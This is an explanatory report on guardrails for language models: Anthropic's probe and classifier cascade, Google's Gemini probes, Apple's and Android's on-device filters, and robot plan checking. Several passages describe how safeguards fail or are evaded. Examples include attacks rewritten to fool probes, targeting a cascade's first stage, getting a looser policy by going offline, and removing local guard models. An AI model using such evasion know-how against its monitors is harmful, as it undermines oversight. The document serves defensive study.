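Anthropic developed its current design in stages, starting with a system without probes called Constitutional Classifiers. The name refers to how Anthropic trained the classifiers, using synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may and may not help with. The rules concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For example, they allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals.

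The first version, from 2025, had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. According to Anthropic, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. It also added 23.7% to computing costs.

Each classifier in this design checked only one half of the conversation, so the design could miss an exchange in which neither the request nor the answer looked harmful alone. Attacks that exploited this also made the model less useful to the attacker. In tests with Claude Opus 4, accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with another. Cunningham and colleagues worry that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's abilities less.

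The first remedy was an exchange classifier, which replaces the two classifiers with one. It checks the prompt, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model generates it, each time with the prompt as context. The exchange classifier uses 50% more compute than the older pair because a larger model now processes the output.

### Adding a cheap first stage

To reduce that overhead, the team built a cascade. A small exchange classifier checks all the traffic, and a larger one, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, checks only what the first one flags. The first stage can tolerate many false positives, but it has to avoid missing attacks, since the larger classifier never checks what the smaller one lets through.

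The average cost of a cascade is easy to estimate:

cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

Here f is the share of traffic that reaches the second stage. In Anthropic's cascade, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If a second-stage check uses 1 unit of compute, the average per request is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for about 77% of that, so a more efficient second stage could save at most about 23%. Replacing the first-stage classifier, which runs on all traffic, can save more, because a probe can do its job with almost no extra compute.

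OpenAI also uses a cascade. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its first stage is a fast classifier that detects whether the content concerns biology, and a more compute-intensive check runs only if it does. Anthropic's first stage instead detects jailbreak attempts, so it should send fewer ordinary biology questions to the second stage.

### A probe and a classifier with a joint verdict

The final design uses a linear probe as the first stage. When its score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe also contributes to the final decision. The system combines the two raw scores, before their conversion to the 0-to-1 scale:

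z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the probe gives a conversation a raw score of 2 and the classifier gives it −4. The weighted sum is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−4) = −0.7, or about 0.33 on the 0-to-1 scale, so a threshold of 0.5 would let the conversation continue. If the classifier gives it 1 instead, the sum is 1.55, or about 0.82, and the system blocks the conversation.

Keeping the probe's score is useful because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming (paid or invited attempts to break a system), their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Attacks succeeded against the probe alone about 1.4% of the time, almost as rarely as against the Haiku classifier. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a good reason to require a second check before any refusal.

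On the same exchanges, the probe and classifier together stopped more attacks than the classifier alone, with about a hundredth of the computation. This result is probably somewhat too favorable, because the attackers were trying to defeat other systems and the team chose the weights for its combined scores using its test data.

#### A month in shadow mode

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the final system in shadow mode on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of queries to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all queries, which it would have refused outside shadow mode. More than 99% of the queries sent to the classifier therefore needed only a little extra computing and would not have been refused.

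The compute formula gives about 0.055 for this arrangement, since the probe adds almost no computation. That is about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43, which matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Share of production traffic refused | Red-teaming attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
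| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% (in shadow mode) | 198,000 | 1 |

The table gives compute relative to the older classifiers, not the main model. If those classifiers added about 24% to the compute needed to run the main model, 3.5% of that overhead is about 0.8% of the main model's compute, close to the "roughly 1%" that Anthropic gives for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

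Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But Anthropic's own rebuilt version of the original design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the drop came before the exchange classifier or the probe was added. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two designs before it, and its main advantage over them is that it uses less compute.

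Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper reports it as a flag rate over all queries. Because genuine requests for help with weapons are rare, many of the 50 refusals per 100,000 queries could have been mistakes.

#### What the red-teamers found

Anthropic offered bounties of up to $35,000 for a jailbreak that worked on eight test questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one such vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. No attack got the model to answer all eight questions at that level of detail.

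This is good evidence that the system takes considerable effort to break, but weaker evidence that it is safer than its predecessors. Suppose the first and last designs were equally hard to break, and vulnerabilities turned up in proportion to the number of attempts. There would still be about a 15% chance that the last campaign found at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities. A similar calculation for the two cascades gives about 50%, so the results barely distinguish between them.

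The comparison has other weaknesses. The systems protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions partway through. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks, which work across most questions in a subject, for the earlier cascade, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. They don't say whether the experts tried the same against the final system, so the lack of a universal jailbreak in the bounty programme shouldn't be very reassuring.

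The team found that some jailbreaks bypassed the classifiers through bugs in the surrounding infrastructure, regardless of how accurate the classifiers were. It recommends testing the entire path from request to answer.

### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and check only the input. The work informed probes that Google has deployed in public versions of Gemini.

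Harmful requests about cyberattacks are hard for any filter to catch because they closely resemble ordinary security work. A programmer who asks how attackers exploited a famous flaw may be trying to fix the same flaw in their company's software.

The team combined a probe with a prompted language model, using two thresholds:

| Probe's score | Decision |
|---|---|
| At or below the lower threshold | Treat the request as harmless |
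| Between the thresholds | Ask the language model to decide |
| At or above the upper threshold | Treat the request as an attack |

With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.95, for example, a request scoring 0.04 would go through, one scoring 0.6 would go to the language model for a second check, and one scoring 0.97 would count as an attack without that check. In Anthropic's system, the probe can't block anything alone. Google's rule saves the computation of checking the most obvious attacks again, but if the probe's score is wrong at either extreme, no second check corrects it.

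A cascade of a probe and a language model made fewer errors than the language model alone, while using the language model for less than 10% of requests. One version, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, did this at about one fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every request. A cascade can be more accurate than either model alone when the two make different errors, because the probe clears some harmless requests that the language model would have flagged.

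These results depend on Google's overall error measure, which weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack because attacks are rare and most customers are harmless. Kramár and colleagues also warn that the uncertainty ranges for most of the cascades overlap, so the cost saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy.

#### Harmful requests in long inputs

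Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, but the team trained most of its probes on short prompts. Many of these probes failed when a harmful request came with a very large amount of harmless code.

Suppose a 100-token request has a raw score of 5 at each token, and the other 899,900 tokens in the prompt each have a raw score of −2. The average is about −1.999, compared with −2 without the request, so a probe that averages over all tokens has virtually no chance of detecting it.

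Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but makes false alarms more likely, because a prompt of 900,000 tokens gives the probe hundreds of thousands of chances to produce a high score by accident. Google's preferred probe limits both problems by computing a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and taking the highest of those averages.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Rewritten attacks missed |
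|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
| Google's preferred probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The second row uses the moving average from Anthropic's 2025 study. It isn't a fair test of Anthropic's current system, which is trained differently and uses every layer. Google's team also says its training setup suited larger probes better than linear ones. Still, the 13.6% false positive rate on long harmless prompts suggests that a probe tested only on short messages may wrongly flag many harmless requests in a coding assistant.

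Training on long prompts also works, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations from so many million-token prompts don't fit in the processors' memory.

#### Attackers who adapt

The last column of the table shows how the classifiers did on attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten to make them harder to detect. Google's preferred probe missed 42.5% of them, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Each attack was rewritten only once, with no feedback on whether it had worked, so a person who can try again after each failure would probably do better.

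Anthropic argues that internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's final output. Google's figures for cyberattacks give little support to this claim, because a model that reads the text caught more of the rewritten attacks than the probe did. Anthropic's red-teaming is stronger evidence, but it tested a probe and a classifier together, on a different subject.

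A cascade also gives attackers a specific target, its first stage. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that if an attacker can make that stage confident a request is harmless, the stronger second stage never receives it. A cascade may therefore do better than its second stage alone on a fixed set of attacks, but worse against someone trying to defeat it. For this reason, the human red-teaming matters more than the hundredfold saving on stored attacks, even though its numbers are small.

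### Dangerous subjects and dangerous requests

A probe that gives high scores to weapons questions may be detecting the subject more than the intent. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) found that streaming probes often flag harmless biology questions because they react to individual technical terms. Experts use the same terms as attackers, so the false alarms mostly affect experts with legitimate questions. The paper's alternative, which uses evidence from across a segment of text, outperformed strong streaming probes on several weapons datasets.

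*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested probes on 70 pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless in each. A probe could score the harmful request higher within a pair and still be of little use as a filter, because a service has to apply one threshold to all requests. Suppose a probe scores the harmful and harmless requests 0.9 and 0.7 in a pair about malware, and 0.6 and 0.4 in a pair about fraud. It ranks both pairs correctly, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful fraud request also blocks the harmless malware request, which might come from a security team responding to an attack.

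This supports using probes to select requests for a second check, which has more context and makes the decision. Even that check can't always distinguish a security team from an attacker, because both may send the same text.

Good test scores are also not enough to justify acting on a probe's alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a monitor that scored 0.94 on a common measure of ranking, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, yet intervening on its alarms made an AI agent less successful. An alarm in the middle of a long task can interrupt work that would have succeeded. The bank's assistant could probably pause before a transfer, but pausing at every third step of a routine search would make it useless.

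### Who can install a probe

Only the organisation that runs the inference engine can read the model's activations. If the bank uses Claude or Gemini through an API, it receives text and perhaps a notice that a filter acted. Neither the bank nor its gateway vendor can add a probe. The bank can still use text classifiers from any supplier, but it has to pay for the duplicate processing that a probe would avoid.

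The provider's probes also reflect its own priorities. The systems that Anthropic and Google describe screen for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and neither would stop the bank's support assistant from recommending gold. The bank still needs its own guardrail for investment advice.

A bank that runs a model with downloadable weights on its own machines can also screen with the model's internal signals. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained probes on Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B without changing the model. The probes have 12.6 million parameters, less than 0.2% of the model's size. Their F1 scores were 99% on WildJailbreak, a benchmark of jailbreak attempts, and 83% and 84% on two other safety benchmarks. The bank could use the same method to train a probe on examples of investment advice. But the study covered only one model and didn't test the probes against people trying to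 evade them.

Although Llama's weights are downloadable, a bank that rents the model through a cloud endpoint has no more access to its activations than to Claude's, unless the cloud provider offers it. If the bank runs the model itself, it also has to maintain the probe. A probe's weights fit the activations of a particular model, so the bank should test and probably retrain the probe whenever it changes or updates the model. A text classifier can stay in place during such a change because the old and new models both produce ordinary text.

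### Anthropic's pause on new releases

Reducing the compute needed for screening didn't settle whether the screening was good enough. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay on slowing the development of the most capable AI systems. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the essay's announcement that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

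The pause is separate from the six-week delay in the headline. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the delay moved the early training of Anthropic's next model from November to January, and that Amodei said no security or safety problem had caused it. Anthropic had updated its Mythos and Fable models in the months before the announcement.

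Neither news report gives the classifiers' error rates or identifies which part of the screening fell short, so the pause isn't evidence against probes specifically. The pause does show that screening that works well for one model may be inadequate for the next. A jailbreak of a more capable model can do more damage, so the same miss rate is harder to accept. Lowering the thresholds would add to the false alarms that users of Claude Fable 5 already complain about.

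## Guardrails on phones, computers and local servers

Some language models run on the customer's own phone or laptop, and a guardrail that has to work there without a connection must run on the device too. Engineers call this edge deployment, but they use "edge" for several places: the user's device, a server on an organisation's premises, and a data centre that a network provider runs close to its customers. (The computer inside a robot also counts.)

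| | Customer's phone or laptop | Server in the bank's building | Network provider's nearby data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | A few gigabytes, which other apps also need | As much as the bank buys | As much as the bank rents |
| Power | Usually a battery | Mains | Mains |
| Connection | None needed | The bank's own network | A short trip over the provider's network |
| Who could read the text | The device's owner and the app | The bank | The bank and possibly the provider |
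| Who can change the guardrail | The maker of the operating system, the app's developer and sometimes the owner | The bank's administrators | The bank or the provider, depending on the contract |

For screening, a nearby data centre differs from an ordinary cloud region mainly in the length of the network trip. A server in the bank's building gives the bank more options, because the bank runs the engine and can attach its own probes. The phone is the hardest place for a guardrail because it has the least memory and belongs to the person whose requests the guardrail screens.

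### Fitting a guard model on a device

A guard model on a phone competes for memory with the model it guards. Developers shrink both by quantization, which means storing each parameter in fewer bits at some cost in accuracy. The size of the weights in bytes is roughly the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight:

| Guard model | Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits |
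|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.6 billion | 1.2 GB | 0.3 GB |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | 6 GB | 1.5 GB |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard, smaller version | 20 billion | 40 GB | 10 GB |

Apple's on-device model also has about 3 billion parameters, according to Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for app developers. If both models were compressed to the same degree, adding Shieldstral would roughly double the memory needed for the weights.

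Meta showed in 2024 that a guard model could run on a phone. Its Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 took up about 440 megabytes and needed up to 2.5 seconds to produce its first token on an ordinary Android phone's processor. Phone timings for newer guard models are scarce, and the nearest figures for Shieldstral come from Apple's M4 Max, a chip for expensive laptops and desktops. If the time per verdict kept growing as it does between 256 and 512 tokens, 4,096 tokens would take about 1.8 seconds on that chip and probably longer on a phone.

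The bank could run GPT-OSS-Safeguard on a server in its building, but using the larger version may not help. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives F1 scores on ToxicChat, a public moderation benchmark, of 79.9% for the version with 20 billion parameters and 79.3% for the version with 120 billion. OpenAI also observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can outperform the model. If the bank has that many examples of investment advice, it could train a much smaller classifier and perhaps run it on phones as well.

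### How Apple's framework screens a request

Most iPhone and Mac developers don't have to bring a guard model, because Apple supplies guardrails with its on-device model. Apps use the model through a toolkit called the Foundation Models framework. Suppose the bank's app asks the phone's model to summarise a customer's fraud report:

1. The app opens a session with the bank's instructions and passes in the customer's text as the prompt.
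2. Apple's guardrails check the input, which includes the instructions, the prompt and any tool calls.
3. If the input passes, the model writes a summary.
4. The guardrails check the summary too, in case a carefully worded prompt got past the first check.
5. If either check finds a violation, the app receives an error and has to decide what to do next.

The error can leave out information that the app needs. *Improved Guardrails Error Handling*, a post on Apple's developer forum, describes this problem in an app that asks people why they want to open social media. The app asks the model whether the user seems to be in deep distress, so that the app can show crisis support. The guardrails often stop the exchange first, so the app never receives the model's answer. The developers want more specific errors so that they can respond to these users.

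The model can also refuse a prompt that the guardrails have let through, and the app then receives a different error. In the thread *Foundation Models*, a developer reported such refusals in a health app that summarises users' own glucose and menstrual cycle data. The app worked on iOS 26, but on the second beta of iOS 27 the model refused every prompt, and loosening the guardrails made no difference.

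#### What app developers can loosen

Developers can choose the guardrails when they create the on-device model, according to Apple's *SystemLanguageModel* (August 2026). The looser setting is called "permissive content transformations". In the forum thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, an Apple engineer recommends it for summarising material such as news articles and says it turns the guardrails off, although the model may still refuse. The setting suits the bank's fraud reports, which often quote threats.

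The permissive setting applies only when the model writes ordinary text. Many apps instead ask for structured data, such as a record with separate fields for a name and a date of birth, and the default guardrails then apply whatever the developer chose. *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data* describes a snooker app in which the guardrails blocked questions about the player Judd Trump, presumably because of his surname. The permissive setting fixed the problem for text answers but not for the structured ones the app needed to draw its player cards.

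*Safety and Best Practices*, a 2026 developer's guide, offers a workaround for the restriction on structured output. The app requests plain text laid out as structured data, then converts it. Because this works, the restriction inconveniences developers without adding much protection.

Since June 2026, developers have also been able to use any language model with the framework, on the device or on a server, according to Apple's *Foundation Models updates*. The guardrail setting belongs to Apple's on-device model, so an app that uses another model presumably has to supply its own checks.

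Apple's guardrails don't cover rules specific to one app. The developer NatashaTheRobot built a study app in which students type a subject, and "Baking Perfect Cookies" would pass Apple's guardrails even though the app isn't meant for it. The bank has the same problem with investment advice. Apple suggests that developers add instructions to the model, a list of forbidden keywords or a purpose-built classifier, and it leaves them responsible for the result.

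#### False alarms

Apple's forum has many complaints about false alarms. In one 2025 beta, a developer found that the guardrails blocked "What is the capital of France?" but allowed the same question about the fictional Gondor and Westeros. The next beta answered both kinds of question. Another developer, building a camping assistant, reported violations on more than half of all prompts, including some about purifying water. These reports can't give an overall error rate because people post when something breaks, but in February 2026 Apple released guardrails that it said would block harmless content less often.

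The same text may also get different results in different countries. Apple's engineer asked developers to include their language and region when they report a false alarm, because these settings affect the guardrails. A bank with customers in several countries should test in each one.

### Gemini Nano and AICore on Android

Android apps reach Google's on-device model, Gemini Nano, through AICore, a service in the operating system. According to Google (2024), the company trains the model for safety, adapts it with further safety-aware fine-tuning, and computes safety signals for both the input and the output. Google's diagram shows these signals and the model's weights inside AICore, so apps send their requests to the service and have no direct access to the model. Google's *Gemini Nano* (2026) also describes the safety filters as built into AICore.

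Developers usually call AICore through ready-made functions for tasks such as summarising, proofreading and rewriting. In 2026 Google also offered direct prompting, which lets an app send the model any instruction. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* (July 2026) makes developers "solely responsible" for the safety of their app's user experience, so the bank still has to test its own feature despite the built-in filters.

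A developer who finds AICore's filters unsuitable can avoid the service. In a talk on Android's AI options, Muntenescu and Gaymond contrast the shared service with LiteRT, which runs models that developers have customised. The bank would then have to provide its own guardrails and find room on the phone for another model.

### Dividing the work between device and cloud

#### Checking on the phone, then calling a cloud model

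The bank's app could look for card numbers in the customer's message, replace them with tags, send the masked text to the cloud model and put the numbers back into its answer. The cloud provider never receives the numbers, and the check uses none of the bank's server time.

However, a customer who modifies the app can skip the check. The bank can still use the check to protect customers' details, because customers have no reason to defeat it. But a check for prompt attacks has to run again at the gateway, where the customer can't alter it.

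Apple's software also seems to check text on the phone when an app calls Apple's cloud model. In *Rate limit from SensitiveContentAnalysisML never lifts when using PCC*, the developer of an app that analyses photos posted a log from a beta of iOS 27. After a dozen or more photos, every cloud request failed, and the log shows that a component with "SafetyGuardrail" in its name had reached a rate limit. If this component is what checks the text, then requests fail when the check can't run. An Apple engineer guessed that the limit on background use of models had played a part.

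#### Running the model on the phone, then checking in the cloud

Alternatively, the phone's model can write the answer, and the app can send it to a screening service such as AWS's ApplyGuardrail before showing it. The bank saves the cost of running a large model and can change its policy for every customer at once. But the text leaves the phone and the feature doesn't work offline, which removes two of the main reasons for running the model locally. This arrangement makes more sense when the text will leave the phone anyway. For example, if a customer uses the phone's model to draft a public review of the bank, the bank can check the review when the customer posts it.

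#### Switching between two models

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that need a larger model than the phone can run. For Apple's own features, the operating system decides which model to use. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) examined this software in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* and found that it chooses without telling the user. It had no setting for using only local models. Proofreading ran on the device, but email summarisation ran in the cloud.

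Apple has become more open about where it sends users' data. In 2026 it began running some new AI features on Google's servers, and 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google Cloud* (2026) reports that a popup now asks the user's permission to send data there.

According to Apple's *Adding server-side intelligence with Private Cloud Compute* (2026), app developers can choose to move a session from the device to the cloud model with a one-line change, and the app's tools and instructions carry over. Developers on Apple's *Foundation Models* forum report that the cloud model has no guardrail setting, so that setting does not carry over.

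| | Apple's on-device model | Apple's cloud model |
|---|---|---|
| Works offline | Yes | No |
| Context window | 4,096 tokens | About 32,000 tokens |
| Requests | Unlimited | A daily limit |
| Guardrails | Default or permissive | No setting for developers |

Two developers described the effects of this difference. One has an app that explains what songs are about. The cloud model refused to finish explaining Elton John's "Tiny Dancer" and Elvis Presley's "In the Ghetto", usually stopping partway through an answer, while the on-device model with permissive guardrails answered the same prompts. The cloud guardrail also blocked a request about the Moody Blues' "Question" and accepted an identical one 52 seconds later.

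The other developer wanted basic facts about sunken warships, such as their depth and the year they sank. The cloud model refused to extract them from Wikipedia articles, although it answered correctly about a ship lost in a cyclone. The on-device model with permissive guardrails never refused, but it made up facts, which is worse than a mistaken refusal for a diver relying on the depth.

### When the connection drops

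Suppose a bank customer on a train pastes a chat with a fraudster, about 6,000 tokens long, into the bank's app and asks for a summary for the fraud desk. The chat doesn't fit in the on-device model's context window, so the app uses Apple's cloud model. Halfway through the answer, the train enters a tunnel and the phone loses its connection.

1. The app receives a network error and deletes the half-written summary, which no check has covered as a whole.
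2. It retries on the device, as Apple recommends when the network is unavailable. It splits the chat into two parts of about 3,000 tokens, which leaves roughly 1,000 tokens in each window for the instructions and the summary.
3. The phone screens each part separately. The bank has chosen permissive guardrails for this feature, so the fraudster's threats are unlikely to block it. But a check on the second part can't take account of anything in the first.
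4. The customer reads the summary and asks the app to cancel her latest payment to the fraudster. The cancellation needs the bank's server, so the app holds the request.
5. When the train leaves the tunnel, the app asks her to confirm, and the bank runs its usual check before the tool call. Sending the held request automatically would be risky, because the latest payment may by then be a different one.

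The app should switch to the local model only after certain errors. If it switches after every failure, requests that the cloud guardrail blocked will go to the phone's model, which has a looser policy and may answer them. This is harmless in an app about songs, but in other apps it would undo the cloud guardrail. A customer could also get the looser policy by turning on aeroplane mode, so for anything both models can do, the app is only as strict as the looser policy.

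Apps can't rely on Apple's status signals to decide when to switch away from the cloud model. In *What signal should drive fallback for PrivateCloudComputeLanguageModel?*, a developer reports taking 1,517 readings of these signals in one day on a beta of macOS 27. Every reading showed the model as available and the quota as healthy, even though the service refused all requests from around the 786th onward. Another developer saw the same mismatch on a released version in October 2026.

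The practical solution is to send the request and act on the type of error that comes back. A network or quota error can trigger the local model, but a guardrail violation should not. This adds little delay, since the blocked requests failed in about 0.23 seconds, while successful ones took 0.9 to 1.4 seconds.

### Whether local screening is more private

If the model and its guardrail both run on the phone, the user's text can stay there. According to a reply in the forum thread *Apple's PCC + Foundation Models*, Apple doesn't log the on-device model's inputs or outputs. But the app can still send the same text to its developer's server.

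Cloud processing can also be fairly private. Dittmar and colleagues describe how Private Cloud Compute separates a request from the person who made it:

1. Apple's identity service confirms that the device may use the system and issues a token, using a kind of signature that prevents anyone from tracing the token to the user.
2. The device exchanges this token for a batch of one-time tokens.
3. It encrypts each request and sends it through another company's relay, which knows the device's internet address but can't read the request.
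4. Apple's server receives the request without that address, answers it and is supposed to delete it.

The researchers found weaknesses in this design, including a value that could link several requests from the same device. Apple limits the risk by giving the necessary data only to the server that processes the request. When Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, it said in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (2026) that its privacy commitments would apply there too.

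#### Repeated misuse

The same separation makes repeated misuse harder to detect. If a fraudster tries 200 wordings of a request for a forged payslip on a Microsoft-hosted model, Microsoft's abuse monitoring can detect the pattern. If the model runs on the fraudster's phone, nobody else sees the attempts, so nobody can link them.

Private Cloud Compute has a similar gap. Apple includes a token in each encrypted request so that it could later act against abusive devices, but it had not implemented this enforcement when Dittmar and colleagues ran their tests between December 2025 and March 2026. Apple did limit how many requests a device could make, which slows an attacker but doesn't show what the requests are for. The loss of a central view therefore comes mainly from keeping requests unlinkable, and it affects private cloud services as well as phones.

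An app could count violations on the phone and pause the feature after, say, ten. This would deter casual misuse, but a determined person could reset the count by reinstalling the app. The app could also send the bank the count without the text, which would give the bank some warning but slightly reduce the user's privacy.

Privacy also makes the guardrail's mistakes harder to find. Apple has to ask developers to send in prompts that the guardrail wrongly blocked, and the feedback file contains the whole session. Apple doesn't see wrongly blocked prompts that nobody reports, or harmful answers that the guardrail missed.

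#### Slow and uneven updates

A cloud provider can change a classifier for everyone in an afternoon, but many changes on phones take effect only when people install an update. As of August 2026, Apple listed three versions of its on-device model, one for iOS 26.0 to 26.3, one for 26.4 and one for 27.0. A jailbreak that Apple fixes in the newest version may still work on phones running an older one. The bank also has to test its feature on all three versions.

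Updates can also break an app whose code hasn't changed. One developer reported in *Plenty of LanguageModelSession.GenerationError.refusal errors after 26.4 update* that refusals rose from almost none to about 30% of requests. Another reported in *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?* that requests that had worked for weeks began to trigger guardrail violations around the release of iOS 26.5. Apple lists no new model for 26.5, so the guardrails may change separately from the model.

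The bank can update its own checks faster than Apple can update the ones built into the phone. If the app downloads its keyword list or classifier from the bank's server, a correction can reach every connected phone within hours. A phone that stays offline will keep using the old version, so the app should disable its riskier features once that version reaches a certain age.

#### Guardrails that the owner can remove

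When people run a model with downloadable weights on their own computer, any guardrail is a separate program that they can choose not to run. They can also raise its threshold until it never flags anything. The model's trained refusals remain, but someone with the weights can retrain the model to weaken those too. The makers of a guard model such as Shieldstral can't stop people from skipping the check, because the guard model screens only the text sent to it.

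Phone makers have more control over their built-in models, since the guardrails are part of the operating system, and an employer can lock down the laptops it issues. Neither can stop someone from running an open model on another machine. A guardrail on the customer's phone is useful to the bank against the model's mistakes and instructions that strangers have hidden in a payment reference, because the customer wants that protection. If a customer tries to misuse the assistant, the bank needs a check on a machine the customer doesn't own.

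## Guardrails in robots

A robot's guardrails have to check movements as well as text, because whether an instruction is safe can depend on surroundings that the text doesn't describe. Suppose the bank buys a robot to carry parcels around its head office, and an employee tells it, "Wait by the door at the end of the corridor." The sentence contains nothing for a text filter to flag, but if the door is a fire exit and the alarm is ringing, the robot will block people's way out.

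*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a box too heavy for the robot and a hot cup of coffee that it shouldn't hand to a child. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) covers harm that an instruction implies but doesn't state. A text filter can also wrongly block a harmless instruction, such as "Bring me the knife" in the staff kitchen.

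Blocking is also more complicated for a robot than for a chatbot, which can return a refusal. If a guardrail stops a robot mid-task, the robot may still be standing in a doorway or holding a parcel over someone's head.

### Layers from slow to fast

Robots need several layers of checks because some take seconds and others must finish within milliseconds. The last column shows how far a robot moving at 1 metre a second travels between checks.

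| Layer | What it checks | Typical rate | Distance between checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction screening | The wording of the request | Once per instruction | – |
| Plan checking | The planned steps, against a map | About once a second | 1 m |
| Camera monitoring by a language model | Whether the task is going as intended | Once every 1 to 5 seconds | 1 to 5 m |
| Movement limits | The speed and path of the next movement | 10 to 50 times a second | 2 to 10 cm |
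| Motor control and force limits | The force at each joint | 500 to 1,000 times a second | 1 to 2 mm |
| Emergency stop | Nothing, because a person presses a button | When needed | – |

If a cloud service takes 250 milliseconds to check whether the way is clear, a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 25 centimetres before it receives the result. If it then brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs another 25 centimetres and half a second to stop. A person walking towards it at 1 metre per second covers 75 centimetres in those 0.75 seconds, so the two need to start at least 1.25 metres apart to avoid a collision. If the check runs on the robot and takes 20 milliseconds, the minimum distance is about 0.79 metres.

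The cloud check also fails if the connection drops, so collision avoidance has to run on the robot. Research on cloud-controlled robots divides the work the same way. *Speculative Policy Orchestration* (2026) keeps the fastest motor control on the robot and moves only path planning to the cloud. *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity* (2026) also keeps safety-critical execution on board. Its method estimates how long the next cloud request will take and guides the robot to a suitable place before sending the request.

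*Speculative Policy Orchestration* hides the network delay by sending movements ahead of time and storing them near the robot. A movement that was safe when the cloud planned it can become dangerous if someone steps into the way before the robot carries it out, so the local check has to run at the moment of execution.

### How RoboGuard checks a plan

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe RoboGuard, a guardrail for robots whose plans come from a language model. It works in six steps:

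1. Before deployment, a designer writes general safety rules in English, such as "do not harm others", and lists the functions that the planner can call. One function drives the robot to a place and another inspects an object.
2. As the robot moves around, its mapping software records places and objects in a graph. The links show which places connect and where the robot can reach each object.
3. A language model reads the rules, the functions and the current map. It reasons step by step and writes constraints that apply the rules to this particular map.
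4. RoboGuard joins the constraints into one formula.
5. The planner, which is a separate language model, turns the user's instruction into a plan. RoboGuard translates the plan into the same notation as the formula and compares the two.
6. If the plan satisfies the formula, the robot carries it out. If not, RoboGuard replaces it with one that does.

The model in step 3 never receives the user's instruction, so a user can't bypass it by presenting a dangerous request as part of a game. Ordinary guard models read the user's text, so they lack this protection.

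#### From a rule to a formula

RoboGuard writes its constraints in linear temporal logic, a notation for the order of events. G means "always", F means "eventually", ! means "not" and → means "implies". This constraint keeps the robot out of the server room:

G(!goto(server_room))

A complete ban would be too strict for the fire exit, because the robot may have to deliver something there. For rules about blocking a place, RoboGuard's instructions to the language model suggest a different form:

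G(goto(fire_exit) → F(!goto(fire_exit)))

This means whenever the robot goes to the fire exit, it must later go somewhere else. The plan "corridor, fire exit" fails because it ends at the exit, while "corridor, fire exit, lobby" passes.

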